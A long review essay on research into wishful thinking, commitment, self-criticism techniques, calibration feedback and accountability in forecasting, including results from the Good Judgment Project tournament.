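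If the same holds for forecasting, a person who hopes a famine will end is less likely to fool herself than one who has built her reputation on saying it will. Most people seem to expect this. Thaler surveyed a separate group, and a large majority thought good news would make people happier. They did not expect people to be biased toward believing either good or bad news, but they did expect bias about people's political party and their own performance.

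Some apparent wishful thinking may also be a different error. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, had people estimate the share of red balls in an urn after seeing a few draws, and fitted a model that allowed for several biases at once. The most common was the hot-hand fallacy, which here means reading too much into a streak. Once the model allowed for this fallacy, fewer people appeared to be optimists or pessimists, although pessimism still caused large errors. Guessing the contents of an urn doesn't threaten anyone's pride, so this doesn't count against Thaler's result on performance. But it does mean that a study that tests only for wishful thinking will probably overestimate it.

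### What people remember a month later

Even people who adjust their beliefs after bad news may not keep the adjustment. Florian Zimmermann, who developed the theory of consistency with Armin Falk, tested this in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2019). He gave people ten puzzles from a standard intelligence test, placed each person in a group of ten, and told them whether they had beaten each of three randomly chosen members, so two people with the same rank could get opposite feedback. Participants then estimated their chance of being in the top half of their group, some immediately, some after fifteen minutes, and others a month later.

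People first adjusted their confidence in the right direction, and Zimmermann saw little sign that they favoured good news. The bias appeared a month later, when people who had received good news were still more confident than they had been before it, but the confidence of those who had received bad news was back near its original level.

In another group, he paid people to recall the feedback itself, and they remembered bad news less accurately than good. A much larger payment improved their recall, so they had not forgotten the bad news entirely. Bad news also had a more lasting effect on people who knew from the start that they would estimate their rank again in a month and that their earnings would depend on that estimate.

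This is a good reason to set a date to review one's forecasts. A forecaster who takes a miss seriously when it happens may sincerely believe she has learned from it, yet be as confident as ever a month later. However, Zimmermann's participants received one piece of feedback about a test they had no need to think about again, while someone who forecasts every week gets more reminders.

### Misjudging one's own marks

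People can misjudge their own performance without wanting to flatter themselves. Weak students usually expect higher marks than they get, while strong students often expect lower marks than they get. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in 1999 that weak performers lack the skill to see how badly they are doing, and that strong performers assume everyone else is equally good.

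Meeran, Goodwin and Yalabik (2016), in *A parsimonious explanation of observed biases when forecasting one's own performance*, offer a simpler account. They asked three cohorts of students at the University of Bath to predict their marks in six multiple-choice tests that counted towards their degrees. The students seemed to start from a typical mark, about 72%, and adjust it too little for their own ability. If two students knew exactly what they deserved but gave the typical mark half the weight, the one heading for 50% would predict 61% and the one heading for 90% would predict 81%. The same mistake would make the first student look vain and the second look modest.

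The researchers could check this explanation in five tests. In two, it accounted for the errors with no sign of any other bias. In the other three, it did not fully account for them. One of those three was a cohort's first test, and nearly everyone overestimated their mark because they had not realised how hard the test would be. Vanity is not an obvious explanation for that either, since in four of the five tests the students on average expected to do worse than their classmates.

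The participants were able students at a selective university, and Meeran and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out other causes. But their result is also a reason to interpret forecasters' records carefully. If the worst forecasters in a group overrate their accuracy and the best underrate theirs, both may be guessing that they are closer to average than they are.

### Hoping for an outcome

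In Coutts's experiment, the chance of $80 did not affect how students updated. *Desirability and information processing* (2017) likewise found no tendency to favour good news about an event that people wanted but that was unrelated to their self-image. But in 2011 Guy Mayraz found wishful thinking in an experiment similar to the coin-toss one described earlier. He showed people charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. He randomly made some of them "farmers", who would earn more if the price was high, and others "bakers", who would earn more if it was low. The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, even though everyone also earned a bonus for accuracy. Increasing the bonus did not remove the difference.

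A price chart is more open to interpretation than a message that is right two times in three, so Kunda would have expected wishes to distort people's reading of the chart more. Later work supports this. Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock. People were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened them, especially when the pattern was hard to make out. Higher pay for accuracy did not significantly help. The evidence available to political and economic forecasters is usually more like the chart than like Coutts's messages.

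The effect of wanting an outcome also depends on how the experimenter asks for the prediction. In 2007 the psychologists Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl pooled the experiments that had varied how much people wanted an outcome. In the classic design, a pack contains some marked cards, and participants win or lose money if one comes up. Participants predicted a marked card more often when it would win them money, but when experimenters asked how likely a marked card was, the money hardly affected the answers.

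Krizan and Windschitl concluded that the evidence for a general desirability bias was much weaker than most psychologists assumed. When asked for a yes-or-no prediction, a person who thinks the chances are about even may choose the outcome she hopes for. If she could answer 50%, she wouldn't have to choose. Forecasters in tournaments that ask for probabilities should therefore be less prone to this kind of wishful thinking than pundits who only name a winner.

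People care more about real elections and teams than about marked cards. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Ben Tappin and colleagues asked 900 Americans whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win, then showed them polling evidence that favoured one candidate. The two answers often differed, so the researchers could separate the effects of wishes and earlier beliefs. People revised their expectations more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. This is among the most direct evidence that wishes affect forecasts of public events. However, a Trump supporter who expected Clinton to win may have distrusted polls for reasons other than wanting Trump to win.

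### Football fans

Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor (2011) tested whether experience reduces wishful thinking by collecting predictions from American football fans in every week of the 2008 season. The fans earned money for accuracy and found out each weekend how wrong they had been. They were still too optimistic about their favourite teams, and just as much after four months as after four weeks. The researchers used differences in which teams the fans liked, and which teams were playing, to show that the fans' wishes caused the bias.

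The result counts against the idea that feedback alone makes people accurate, since the fans got plenty of quick, indisputable feedback. But nobody made them review their old predictions and ask what had gone wrong, so the study does not test whether post-mortems work. An individual fan's results are also noisy. If she gives her team a 65% chance every week when the true chance is 55%, it will win on average only about one and a half fewer games than she expects in a sixteen-game season, which she could easily put down to bad luck.

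Simmons and Massey (2012) then asked whether fans believed their own predictions. They offered fans either $5 or $50 for correctly naming the winner of one game. Half of the fans predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest predicted a game between two teams they didn't care about. Supporters were much more likely than neutral fans to pick the supporters' team, even when offered $50. Many also answered later questions in ways that suggested their predictions were sincere.

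Money may not always get people to reveal their beliefs. Carey Morewedge, Simone Tang and Richard Larrick (2018) offered people bets against the sports teams and presidential candidates they supported. Such a bet works like insurance, since the fan gets either a victory or some money. In two of their studies, more than 45% of college sports fans turned down a free $5 bet against their own team, even though they could not have lost money by taking it, however sure they were that the team would win.

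So optimism can't explain the refusals. Morewedge and colleagues found that people felt taking the money would show them to be disloyal, and they accepted more readily when the reward was larger or the bet had nothing to do with their identity. A fan who names her team as the winner for $50 may be expressing the same loyalty. The problem could also affect the experiments on intelligence, where researchers often measure confidence by letting people choose between a bet on their own score and a lottery. People who enjoy backing themselves will look more confident than they are.

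Self-image and wanted outcomes are hard to separate here, because a devoted supporter would be disappointed if the team lost and would also see betting on a loss as a betrayal. An analyst who has spent ten years arguing that a country will become a democracy might feel the same way when asked to estimate the probability that it will.

### Saying it first

Many forecasters have already told someone what they think. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tested the effect of committing to an answer, with students who judged the lengths of lines while other people gave obviously wrong answers. Before learning what the others had said, some students wrote their own answer on a child's erasable pad and wiped it off. Some wrote it on paper they would throw away, and some signed the paper and knew they would hand it in. Students who had written nothing went along with the others' wrong answers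 most often. Those who had used the erasable pad did so less often, and those who had written on paper did so least. Signing the paper made little further difference.

In this case stubbornness made people more accurate, because everyone else was wrong. A forecaster who writes down her own estimate before reading other people's protects herself from their errors in the same way.

Falk and Zimmermann tested the opposite case, in which the later information was useful. Participants who had stated an estimate before receiving this information gave it less weight than those who had not, although it would have improved their answers. In another of their experiments, participants playing employers valued consistency in others, and those playing workers expected them to. This fits their theory that people stick to an answer to look competent.

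Responsibility for a failure can have a stronger effect. In 1976, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some students made the first investment themselves, while others read that a predecessor had made it. They then learned how it had turned out and divided another $20 million. Students whose own investment had failed gave the same part of the company an average of about $13 million of the new money, while the averages in the other three groups were between $8 million and $10 million.

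Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, which means holding to an earlier position more firmly after the evidence has gone against it. There can be a good reason to spend more on a failing division, but it would apply equally if a predecessor had chosen to fund that division. Staw's students decided how to spend money but didn't have to say how likely the division was to recover. An executive can keep funding a division while privately giving it a 20% chance of recovery.

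### Private and public confidence

Cao and Papadokonstantaki, in *Self-Presentation*, compared what people say in private with what they say to others. In early 2025 they brought together 484 students at Washington University in St. Louis, in groups of three to five. Each student gave the probability that she was in the top half on an intelligence test, and in the top half for looks, as rated by the others. She also gave the probability that one suitcase cost more than another. She reported each figure once to the experimenters alone and once to the group. From their results, one can work out what an average student would tell the group:

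| Topic | Shared figure if she privately says 20% | Shared figure if she privately says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 29% | 74% |
| Looks | 27% | 68% |
| Suitcases | 24% | 78% |

Some of this drift towards the middle may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give the same answer twice. But the drift was stronger when students were asked about themselves. They lowered their figure for the group 21% of the time on intelligence and 29% on looks, compared with 11% on suitcases. Some said they hadn't wanted to look arrogant. Others had raised a low figure to avoid seeming unconfident.

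Fear of being wrong in public does not seem to be the reason. In half of the sessions, everyone later learned everyone else's results, and this made no difference to what students shared. The researchers also asked students what they would share if told for certain that they were in the top half, and many still gave less than 100%.

As a result, the shared figures were a worse guide than the private ones to who was in the top half. An audience can distort a forecast in either direction, since television pundits have reason to sound more certain than they are, while a student among strangers has reason to sound modest. The effect on the accuracy of any one forecast is small. If the right probability is 80%, saying 74% adds only 0.004 to the expected Brier score, and saying 68% adds less than 0.015. The distortion does more harm to listeners who are trying to decide whose judgment to trust.

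### Sticking to an answer without a self-image

Making a choice may reduce people's attention to later evidence, whether or not they care how they look. Zohar Bronfman and colleagues (2015) showed people a series of numbers and asked them to estimate the average. Partway through, participants sometimes had to choose whether the average so far was high or low. After choosing, they were less sensitive to the numbers that followed, and their final estimates were worse. They may have been protecting their pride, but they had very little pride at stake in a quick judgment about some numbers.

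A 2025 experiment on language models by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, supports the same conclusion. They asked older models such as Gemma 3 and GPT-4o a question with two possible answers. They then gave each model advice from another model, stated how accurate that adviser was, and asked for a final answer. The researchers could remove a model's memory of its first answer by leaving that answer out of the text, which is impossible with a person. The models changed their answers less often when the text included their first answer, but not when it attributed that answer to a different model. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so the effect was not a general reluctance to change answers. The models had no reputation to lose in the experiment, and the result doesn't require them to have a self-image. They may have picked up the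 habit from their training text, which was written by people who like to be consistent. Still, a forecaster may stick to her first number only because she can see it and knows it is hers.

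## Experiments that try to make people more self-critical

If people stick to an answer because it is theirs, an obvious remedy is to make them argue against it. Psychologists have also tried showing people their scores, making them justify themselves to someone else, and reassuring them of their own worth before giving them unwelcome evidence. Many of these experiments measured only people's confidence or reasoning, so they don't show whether judgments improved. A forecaster who lowers all her probabilities by five percentage points, for example, may look less overconfident but be no better at telling which events will happen.

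### Writing down the case against

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that people are overconfident because they look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, each person just chose an answer and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer.

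In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote only one or two reasons. Some wrote a reason for their choice, some a reason against it, and some one of each. The table compares the same people's answers without and with written reasons. The last column is the part of the Brier score that comes from poor calibration, so lower is better.

| What people wrote | Correct answers | Average confidence | Calibration penalty |
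|---|---|---|---|
| Every reason on both sides | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One reason against their choice | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One reason for their choice | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One reason of each kind | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Listing every reason improved the overall Brier score from 0.246 to 0.209. Without the lists, these people barely beat the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. A little under half of the improvement came from better calibration. The rest came from people choosing more correct answers and being better at telling which of their answers were correct, but neither change was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the lists made people's confidence more realistic, but only weak evidence that they helped people find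 the right answer.

Writing a single reason had a much smaller effect. Koriat and colleagues concluded that only the reason against helped, because it significantly improved calibration, and they were puzzled that asking for one reason of each kind did not. But the calibration penalty fell by 0.006 in both of these groups, so the experiment gives little evidence that one instruction worked better than the other.

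People also found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 people asked for a reason against their choice, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour of it. Those who did list opposing reasons made little use of them. In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the strength of each reason they gave. Their confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer, and zero with the strength of their first reason for the rejected one. Thinking about the other side made people slightly less confident in all their answers, but not more doubtful where the other side had a better case.

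In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) studied people with more to defend than an answer about the Sabines. They gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it doesn't. Readers in this position usually think the study they agree with is better designed, and end up surer of their original view. This still happened when the researchers asked students to be as fair as possible, but not when they told students to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the same study the same way if it had found the opposite.

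A forecaster can easily ask this question, but the experiment could not show that asking it made anyone more accurate, because the researchers did not know whether the death penalty deters murder. A person with good grounds for her view may become too easy to persuade if she rates every study as though she had no prior knowledge.

The same technique can reduce the influence of a number someone else has suggested. In a 2000 study, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a price that was too high or too low. Those who first listed arguments against the price were less influenced by it.

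It also helps with hindsight bias. Koriat and colleagues describe earlier work by Fischhoff in which warning people about the bias, or urging them to work harder, did not reduce it. Having them write a short explanation of how the other outcome could have happened reduced it a great deal. A forecaster reviewing a success could likewise spend a few minutes explaining how she might have been wrong. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reviews such methods and reaches a similar view, that telling people about biases is the least expensive method and also the least effective.

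### Making a second estimate

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had people criticize their first estimate and make a second, then averaged the two. The average can be better than the first estimate even if the second is worse. Suppose the right answer is 100 and someone first guesses 110. A second guess of 80 is twice as far off, but the average is 95, which is closer than either guess. The average beats her first guess whenever her second is between 70 and 110.

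Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it had been too high or too low, and estimate again. The others simply estimated again. Averaging the two estimates reduced the typical error by 4.1% for the self-critical students and by only 0.3% for the others. About a quarter of the self-critical students became less accurate. Averaging a student's first estimate with that of another randomly chosen student reduced the error by 7.1%.

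The benefit of self-criticism disappeared when White and Antonakis analysed the same data differently in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated how much each student improved on each event and taken the student's median. Students who simply estimated again gave the same date 20% of the time, while the self-critical students almost never did. Repeated answers count as zero improvement, and the median was zero for 29 of the 51 students in the comparison group. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, from an error of about 131 years to about 126.

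Herzog and Hertwig's reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), accepted that the advantage depended on the measure. But they saw nothing wrong with a measure that reflects people's reluctance to change their answers, since their instructions were meant to get people to produce a different estimate. This is reasonable, but forecasters want smaller errors, and these data don't clearly show that self-criticism reduces them. The benefit of averaging one's own guesses is better established, and Steegen (2014) confirmed it in a large replication whose methods were fixed in advance.

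One step in Herzog and Hertwig's instructions, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, may even do harm. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine experiments with 8,465 people to test this step. In one, 610 people predicted the winners and margins of eight professional basketball games and then predicted them again. The researchers judged accuracy by the bookmakers' predicted margins, which depend less on luck than the results do.

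| | Simply predicted again | First said whether the margin would be bigger |
|---|---|---|
| Second prediction moved the right way | 64% | 57% |
| Average beat the first prediction | 55% | 50% |
| Second prediction was more extreme | 30% | 44% |

In the first five experiments, people's first guesses were too extreme about three-quarters of the time. When they simply guessed again, they tended to move back towards the middle, which usually helped. Having to choose which direction to revise in made them more likely to move further from the middle. Someone who had predicted a win by eight points might decide that the team was very strong and say ten. Having to choose a direction did help when the right answer was extreme, because people's first guesses were then usually too moderate.

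Philippe van de Calseyde and Emir Efendić also tried to get a different second guess, by asking people to answer as someone they often disagree with would. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates*, they reported that this made estimates more accurate in five experiments with 6,425 people. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found no gain. Three further experiments with 2,884 people, described in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, suggest that the technique improves answers to difficult questions and worsens answers to easier ones.

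Imagining a disagreement can also do harm when the right answer is near the end of the scale. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’* gives the example of the share of American adults with a mobile phone, which was 95%. People who imagined a disagreement gave second guesses that were much too extreme, and their averages got worse. Forecasters often face questions like this. If a forecaster rightly gives a coup a 2% chance and imagines that an opponent would say 30%, averaging the two produces a forecast of 16%.

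A simpler method is to wait before guessing again. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* describes research in which the longer people waited between two guesses, the less alike the guesses were and the more averaging them helped. No matter how many of their own guesses people averaged, about half of the original error would have remained.

### Splitting a question into scenarios

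People can also become less accurate by considering too many possibilities. Tetlock ran an exercise with some of his political experts around the time of a referendum on whether Quebec should leave Canada. When he first asked them whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then split the question into many scenarios that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony in different ways. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average.

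Foxes, Tetlock's term for experts who draw on many ideas and change their minds fairly readily, did worst, with a total of 2.09. They were probably better than the others at imagining how each scenario might come about, and imagining a scenario in detail makes it seem more likely.

Scaling the probabilities back down to a total of 100% does not restore the lost accuracy. Suppose an expert gives a break-up of Canada a 10% chance. He then thinks of four ways it could happen and gives each 15%, and of five ways Canada could stay together and gives each 20%. His total is 160%, and after scaling, a break-up has a 37.5% chance. Canada stayed together, so his Brier penalty would have risen from 0.01 to 0.14.

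Tetlock's foxes did adjust their totals, but their accuracy still fell to the level of the hedgehogs, who interpret most things through one big idea. The hedgehogs did not become more open-minded. Collins thinks this should worry people who recommend pre-mortems, in which a group imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. But accuracy in the Quebec experiment seems to have fallen because people put a probability on every scenario. A forecaster can instead imagine several ways of being wrong and then make a single forecast, as Koriat's volunteers did with their lists of reasons.

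### Learning from scores

Researchers have also tried showing people how well they have done. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people assess probabilities for 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after every session. On questions about as hard as Koriat's, the 12 participants' average confidence exceeded their share of correct answers by 6.3 percentage points at the start and by only 2 points at the end. Almost all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback, and another 2,000 questions added very little. A shorter version of the training, with three sessions, produced the same pattern.

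The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. Koriat and colleagues, two of whom had run the training, thought people had mostly learned to make simple adjustments to their stated probabilities. A person who discovers that she is right only 75% of the time when she says 90% can start saying 80%. This helps until she meets easier questions, on which her 90% would have been correct.

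In a 2024 study, *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The course gave the analysts repeated feedback and taught them to assume that each judgment was wrong and explain why. They were overconfident before the course when giving ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, and better calibrated afterwards. But when they judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was bigger, they were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards.

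Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made analysts less confident without making them better at judging what they knew. The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the change, but a warning against overconfidence doesn't suit people who are already too cautious.

The kind of feedback matters too. For *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Some learned only what had happened. Others also learned about their calibration, such as how often the events they put at 70% had occurred, or about their resolution. Calibration feedback made people better calibrated, and the improvement came all at once, between the second and third sessions. Learning the outcomes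 alone had very little effect. This may be why the football fans in the previous section stayed so optimistic, since they saw every result but nobody showed them how often their predictions had come true.

How much forecasters learn from outcomes can depend on how the outcomes are presented. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (1995), Dilek Önkal and Gülnur Muradoğlu gave one group plain outcomes, a second group outcomes in the same format as their forecasts, and a third group an overall score with details of their calibration. All three groups became better calibrated, but only the second and third also became more skilful.

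Feedback can sometimes teach people more than to lower all their confidence estimates. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), Bolger and Önkal-Atay asked people to look at a series of past values and give a range that would contain later ones with a stated probability. Their ranges were too narrow at first, but after feedback they did much better on new series, without simply making every range very wide. They seemed to have learned to judge how much each series varied at random, a skill that should carry over to other series of the same kind.

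Feedback about oneself does not replace knowledge of the subject. Stone and Opel (2000) asked people to judge which period works of art came from. Some received feedback on their calibration, which made them less overconfident but no better at telling the periods apart. Others received a lesson in art history, which helped them tell the periods apart but did not improve their calibration.

For most forecasters, knowledge will matter more than calibration. Koriat's volunteers showed fairly typical overconfidence when they answered without listing reasons, yet perfect calibration alone would have improved their Brier score only from 0.246 to 0.224.

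### Having to answer for a judgment

People may think harder if they expect to justify themselves. Tetlock and Jae Il Kim tested this in 1987 by showing students some of a real person's answers to a personality test and asking them to predict that person's other answers. Some students learned before they saw the material that they would have to explain their reasoning to the researchers. Others learned this only afterward, and a third group never had to explain anything.

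The students who knew from the start that they would have to explain themselves noticed more contradictions in the people they read about, predicted their answers more accurately and were less overconfident. Those who found out afterwards did no better than those who never had to explain. The predictions had right and wrong answers, so this is better evidence about accuracy than most experiments of this kind. The experiment also shows that concern for one's image can do some good, since the students' only reason to take more care was to avoid looking foolish.

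Two years later, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found that the same concern can make people defensive. They asked students for their views on political questions, and told some of them that they would have to justify these views to another person. Students who knew that person's opinion moved towards it. Students who didn't know it thought about the question in a more complex way and considered more objections, but only if they had not yet stated a view. Those who had already stated one spent most of their effort defending it.

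The students may have wanted to look sensible in each case. Before people take a position, they can best prepare for an unknown critic by working out what the critic might say. Once they have taken one, changing their minds would be embarrassing, as in Falk and Zimmermann's model of consistency, so they prepare a defence. A columnist who has predicted a recession since January is in this position when an interviewer asks about it in June. If the interviewer asks about something she has never written about, the same wish to look sensible may make her more careful. But the students were giving opinions, and Tetlock and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's views became more accurate.

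Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that it encourages self-criticism only under fairly specific conditions. People have to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience has to be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reach their judgments than in a particular result. Television interviews rarely meet these conditions, and neither do meetings with a boss whose opinion everyone knows.

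Lerner and Tetlock concluded that even ideal accountability reduces only errors caused by too little effort, and cannot give people knowledge they don't have. Trying harder can also make judgments worse, as with the irrelevant information mentioned earlier.

Many early experiments suggested that people should have to justify how they reached a judgment (process accountability) rather than answer for whether it proved right (outcome accountability). In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people were less prone to put more money into their own failing investments when they expected others to judge them on how they had made the decision, whatever the result.

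Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) found a different pattern in a much longer study. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who had to answer for something were more accurate than those who did not. People who answered for their accuracy did better than people who answered for their reasoning, and their lead grew over time, but the reasoning group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others forecast.

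The length of the tournament may explain the difference. In a laboratory session, people who worry about the result can do little about it, because they usually make only one decision. Over ten months, tournament forecasters see many results and can change their methods. The stakes also differ, because an executive with one failing investment has that decision to defend, while a forecaster can make up for a bad miss on the next hundred questions.

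Accountability can also make people too cautious. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Related work found that they were most underconfident where accountability pressure was likely to be especially high. An analyst who says 60% when she believes 90% is harder to blame if she is wrong, but she gives her readers much less information. These studies compared analysts already in their jobs, so the more closely watched ones may have differed in other ways.

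### Reassuring people about themselves

If people reject evidence because it threatens their self-image, they should accept it more readily when they feel secure. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in the 1980s that people mainly want to see themselves as good and competent overall, and that being reminded of a strength makes it easier for them to admit a fault in another area. Researchers usually test this idea, called self-affirmation theory, by asking people to write for a few minutes about a value that matters to them, such as friendship or a sense of humour, and then showing them unwelcome information. The comparison group writes about a value that is unimportant to them, or about something trivial.

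Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Steele applied this to political beliefs in 2000. Students with strong views on the death penalty read evidence against their position, and those who had first written about an important value found it more persuasive. In another experiment, on abortion, affirmed students were more critical of someone who argued for their own side, and less confident in their opinions. The writing had nothing to do with either subject, so it gave the students no new reason to change their minds, which supports the idea that they had been protecting themselves.

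Later results on politics have been much weaker. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2019 that showing people a graph reduced their mistaken beliefs about politically sensitive facts, but self-affirmation did not consistently make them more willing to accept such facts. In 2022, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together experiments by several research teams, who had used different writing exercises, and found that self-affirmation had little effect on attitudes, factual beliefs, belief in conspiracy theories or opinions of news sources.

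Self-affirmation has done better in health research, where the unwelcome evidence might be about a person's smoking or drinking. Tracy Epton and colleagues pooled these experiments in 2015 and found that affirmed people were slightly more willing to accept the message. The average effect was about 0.17 standard deviations, which means that about 57% of affirmed people would be more accepting than the median person in the comparison group.

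None of these experiments scored people's forecasts. Even the original results show only that students became easier to persuade, which would make a forecaster more accurate when the evidence is good and less accurate when it is misleading. The experiments that failed in politics don't prove that self-image is unimportant there, because a few minutes of writing about friendship may not reassure people much.

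## Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project asked thousands of volunteers several hundred questions about world events, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. It competed against four other university-based teams in the intelligence community's tournament and won. The researchers randomly chose which volunteers received training and which worked in teams, so they could measure the effect of each. They couldn't assign people to be open-minded or to change their minds often, so their findings about those traits are only correlations.

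Volunteers needed a degree and took about two hours of tests before they started. They earned $150 to $250 a year in gift certificates for answering enough questions, regardless of accuracy. The only rewards for accuracy were a place on a leaderboard and, for the top 2%, an invitation to join the superforecasters the following year. The project therefore relied largely on pride to make people care about their scores.

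Other kinds of stake were mostly weak or missing. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues point out in *Small steps to accuracy* that a change of leader in Zimbabwe is unlikely to stir a mostly American group as much as US politics would. Probably few of the volunteers had a public position to defend on such questions. The results therefore apply best to people who mainly want to be accurate, and only loosely to a pundit who has spent years predicting one outcome.

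### An hour of training

Each year the project gave some forecasters a course that took less than an hour, and gave others nothing. In the first year there were two versions. One taught people about probability, for example to ask how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. The other taught them to imagine best and worst cases and to question their assumptions. Chang and colleagues compared the average Brier scores of people who worked alone, on the 0-to-2 scale:

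| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (probability course) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 (scenario course) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

This is unusually good evidence that a method improves forecasts. Forecasters were randomly assigned to take the course or not, the questions were about real events, and the trained group did significantly better in all four years. One weakness is that the analysis left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer in a year. If the course discouraged some of the weaker forecasters from answering questions, it would look more effective than it was.

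The trial tested the course as a whole, so its results don't show which advice helped. In the first year, the project summed up the course in the acronym CHAMP, where the P stood for predictable biases. By the third year there were ten principles, the acronym was CHAMPS KNOW, and the P stood for post-mortem analysis. The gains were larger before post-mortems had their own letter than afterwards, but the questions, the volunteers and much of the course changed as well, so the results don't show whether post-mortems helped or did harm.

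Working in a team helped more than the training course did. The project put some volunteers into groups of about 15 who could share news and challenge each other's reasoning online, with instructions on how to criticise constructively. Mellers and colleagues found that in the first two years, accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with being in a team and 0.17 with training. The project also assigned people to teams at random, so the difference in accuracy was an effect of teamwork. Part of the reason may be that teammates read each other's reasoning, but it may also be that they found useful articles for each other.

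### Forecasts that came with a post-mortem

The tournament does have some data on post-mortems, and at first sight they look terrible. In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. Chang and colleagues then compared the scores of the forecasts, after adjusting for how hard each question was. Lower scores are better:

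| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes (how often similar events happen) | 580 | 0.17 |
| Any of the ten | 4,627 | 0.42 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |

Chang and colleagues think the post-mortems probably did not cause the bad scores, because people normally write one after a forecast has gone wrong. If a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 90% chance and it collapses, her forecast has already failed by the time she writes the post-mortem.

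This explanation is plausible, but 88 cases are too few to test it. The analysis also treats the forecasters' explanations as independent, although a few people or one surprising event could have produced many of them. More importantly, a post-mortem is meant to improve the next forecast, but these scores are for the forecasts being explained. Testing whether reviewing helped would require scores from the same people's later forecasts.

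The poor result for "other perspectives" may have a similar cause. People probably look for other views when they feel unsure, and adjusting for how hard a question was for everyone doesn't account for how hard it was for one forecaster. The good result for comparison classes needs the same caution, since people may have used them most when an obvious class was available.

### A year of seeing one's scores

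Chang and colleagues found that an earlier year of participation brought no significant improvement by itself. This suggests that people don't learn much from their own results without prompting, since the project's website updated volunteers' scores whenever a question closed. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both averaged 0.39. In the third, the untrained veterans averaged 0.36, slightly worse than the newcomers' 0.33.

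The comparison is a little unfair to the veterans. Their best 2% had left to become superforecasters, and the third year's newcomers included people who had already forecast for rival teams. There were also only 46 untrained newcomers in the second year and 60 in the third, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected, though a large one should have shown up. The volunteers saw an overall score and a rank, whereas feedback in the laboratory studies worked best when it showed people how well calibrated they were.

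### Is updating three times as important as intelligence?

*Superforecasting* makes a much stronger claim for self-improvement. Tetlock and Gardner write that the best predictor of becoming a superforecaster was "perpetual beta", their name for commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself. They say it was roughly three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence, the next best.

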